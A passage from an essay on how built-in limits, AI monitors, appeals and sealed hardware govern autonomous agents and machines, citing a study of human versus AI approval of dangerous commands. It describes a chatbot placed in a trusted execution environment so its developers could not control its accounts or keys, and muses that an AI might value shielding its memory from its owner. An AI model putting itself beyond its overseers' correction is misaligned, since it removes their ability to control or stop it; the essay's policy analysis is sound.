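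Nozick also argued that a state that restricts people because of what they might do must compensate them for the disadvantage. Someone with epilepsy who is forbidden to drive, for example, might never have caused an accident. Most of the wrongful stops in the first calculation affect agents that have done nothing wrong. By the same reasoning, the people whom the monitor protects should help cover the owners' losses.

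### A limit that cannot listen

A human supervisor can allow more freedom than slow gears because she can hear an explanation and make an exception, but the agent or its owner then depends on her goodwill. She may favour one company over another or be in a bad mood. Slow gears impose the same limit on everyone, and their owner knows in advance exactly what they will allow.

A supervisor who is open to good reasons can also be persuaded by bad ones, or may not pay attention. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic inserted dangerous commands among the actions that Claude Code asked people to approve. The testers caught 13.6 percent of these commands and an AI monitor caught 89 percent, according to Hyrax's *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14* (2026). Anthropic then made the monitor the default for individual and team subscribers, according to its announcement, *Auto mode is now the default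 in Claude Code*.

The study is strong evidence against asking people to approve every action. It is weaker evidence against having them hear occasional appeals, because a reviewer with ten cases a day can read each one properly. A limit that allows no appeal is therefore worse than a supervisor who can be persuaded, if exceptions are common and somebody has time to consider them. The limit is better when exceptions are rare, or when a mistaken one could kill someone before anybody noticed.

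### Hardware that protects the agent from its owner

Sealed hardware can also give an agent more independence. If the agent runs in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor, the machine's owner cannot rewrite its instructions or take its keys.

In October 2024 the AI company Nous Research and a team from Flashbots, a cryptocurrency research organisation, ran a chatbot inside a trusted execution environment and let it create the passwords for its own account on the social network X and the key to its own cryptocurrency wallet. The developers could therefore no longer post in its name or spend its money. They could still switch off the computer, and they had arranged for the program to return the passwords after a set time.

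The experiment made the chatbot independent in a narrow legal and technical sense. It is not evidence that the chatbot wanted independence or gained anything from it. But for an AI with real interests, control of its own memory and money could matter a great deal. An owner who could edit the AI's memories could remove its wish to leave, and sealed hardware would prevent such editing as effectively as it prevents tampering with a speed limit.

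This protection depends on the hardware, and given the cheap attacks on Intel's and AMD's environments, a determined owner could probably recover such an agent's keys. Stronger hardware would protect the agent better but also make it harder to stop if it turned to crime, which is the problem Hu and Rong raise. A sensible design would seal the agent's memory and keys against its owner but give a court or another independent body control of a separate off-switch.

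### Limits that take away less

Designers can reduce wrongful stops by applying simple, exact rules first and sending only the remaining actions to a judge. Suppose these rules can clear 99 percent of the million daily actions in the first example, and all ten forbidden actions are among the 10,000 that remain. A judge with the same 0.1 percent false-alarm rate then makes about 10 wrongful stops a day instead of 1,000. Exact rules also leave less to argue about, because an owner can measure whether her robot was doing 5 km/h but not whether it was "driving considerately".

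Keeping records on the device protects privacy and still gives the owner evidence in a dispute. The delivery robot could store its speed, position and reasons for stopping for a month, then delete them. Nobody would see the records unless an inspector had grounds to ask or the owner wanted to challenge a stop. The owner needs a legal right to read them. The EU's Machinery Regulation doesn't give that right to workers whose machines keep similar logs.

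A built-in limit can put an expiry date on a machine's permission to operate or on the restriction itself, with opposite effects on freedom. When the permission expires, the machine stops until somebody renews it, whereas an expired restriction leaves the machine free unless somebody can still justify the rule. Expiring permissions make sense for an armed drone, but expiring restrictions would be fairer for home computers. A threshold that seemed reasonable in 2026 could cover ordinary machines ten years later, and regulators would have to defend it again to keep it.

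Appeals become affordable once the judge makes only about 20 stops a day. A reviewer who spends 15 minutes on each needs five hours. If she decides 95 percent of cases correctly, she releases nine or ten of the ten wrongly blocked actions and lets through one forbidden action every two days. But an agent that could appeal the same decision 20 times, to reviewers who each had an independent 5 percent chance of getting it wrong, would win at least once with probability

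1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

so each blocked action should get one appeal, with a second only if there is new evidence. Appeals take time, so they suit payments and deleted files better than a robot in front of a lorry. For the robot, the owner can use the appeal afterwards to get the rule changed.
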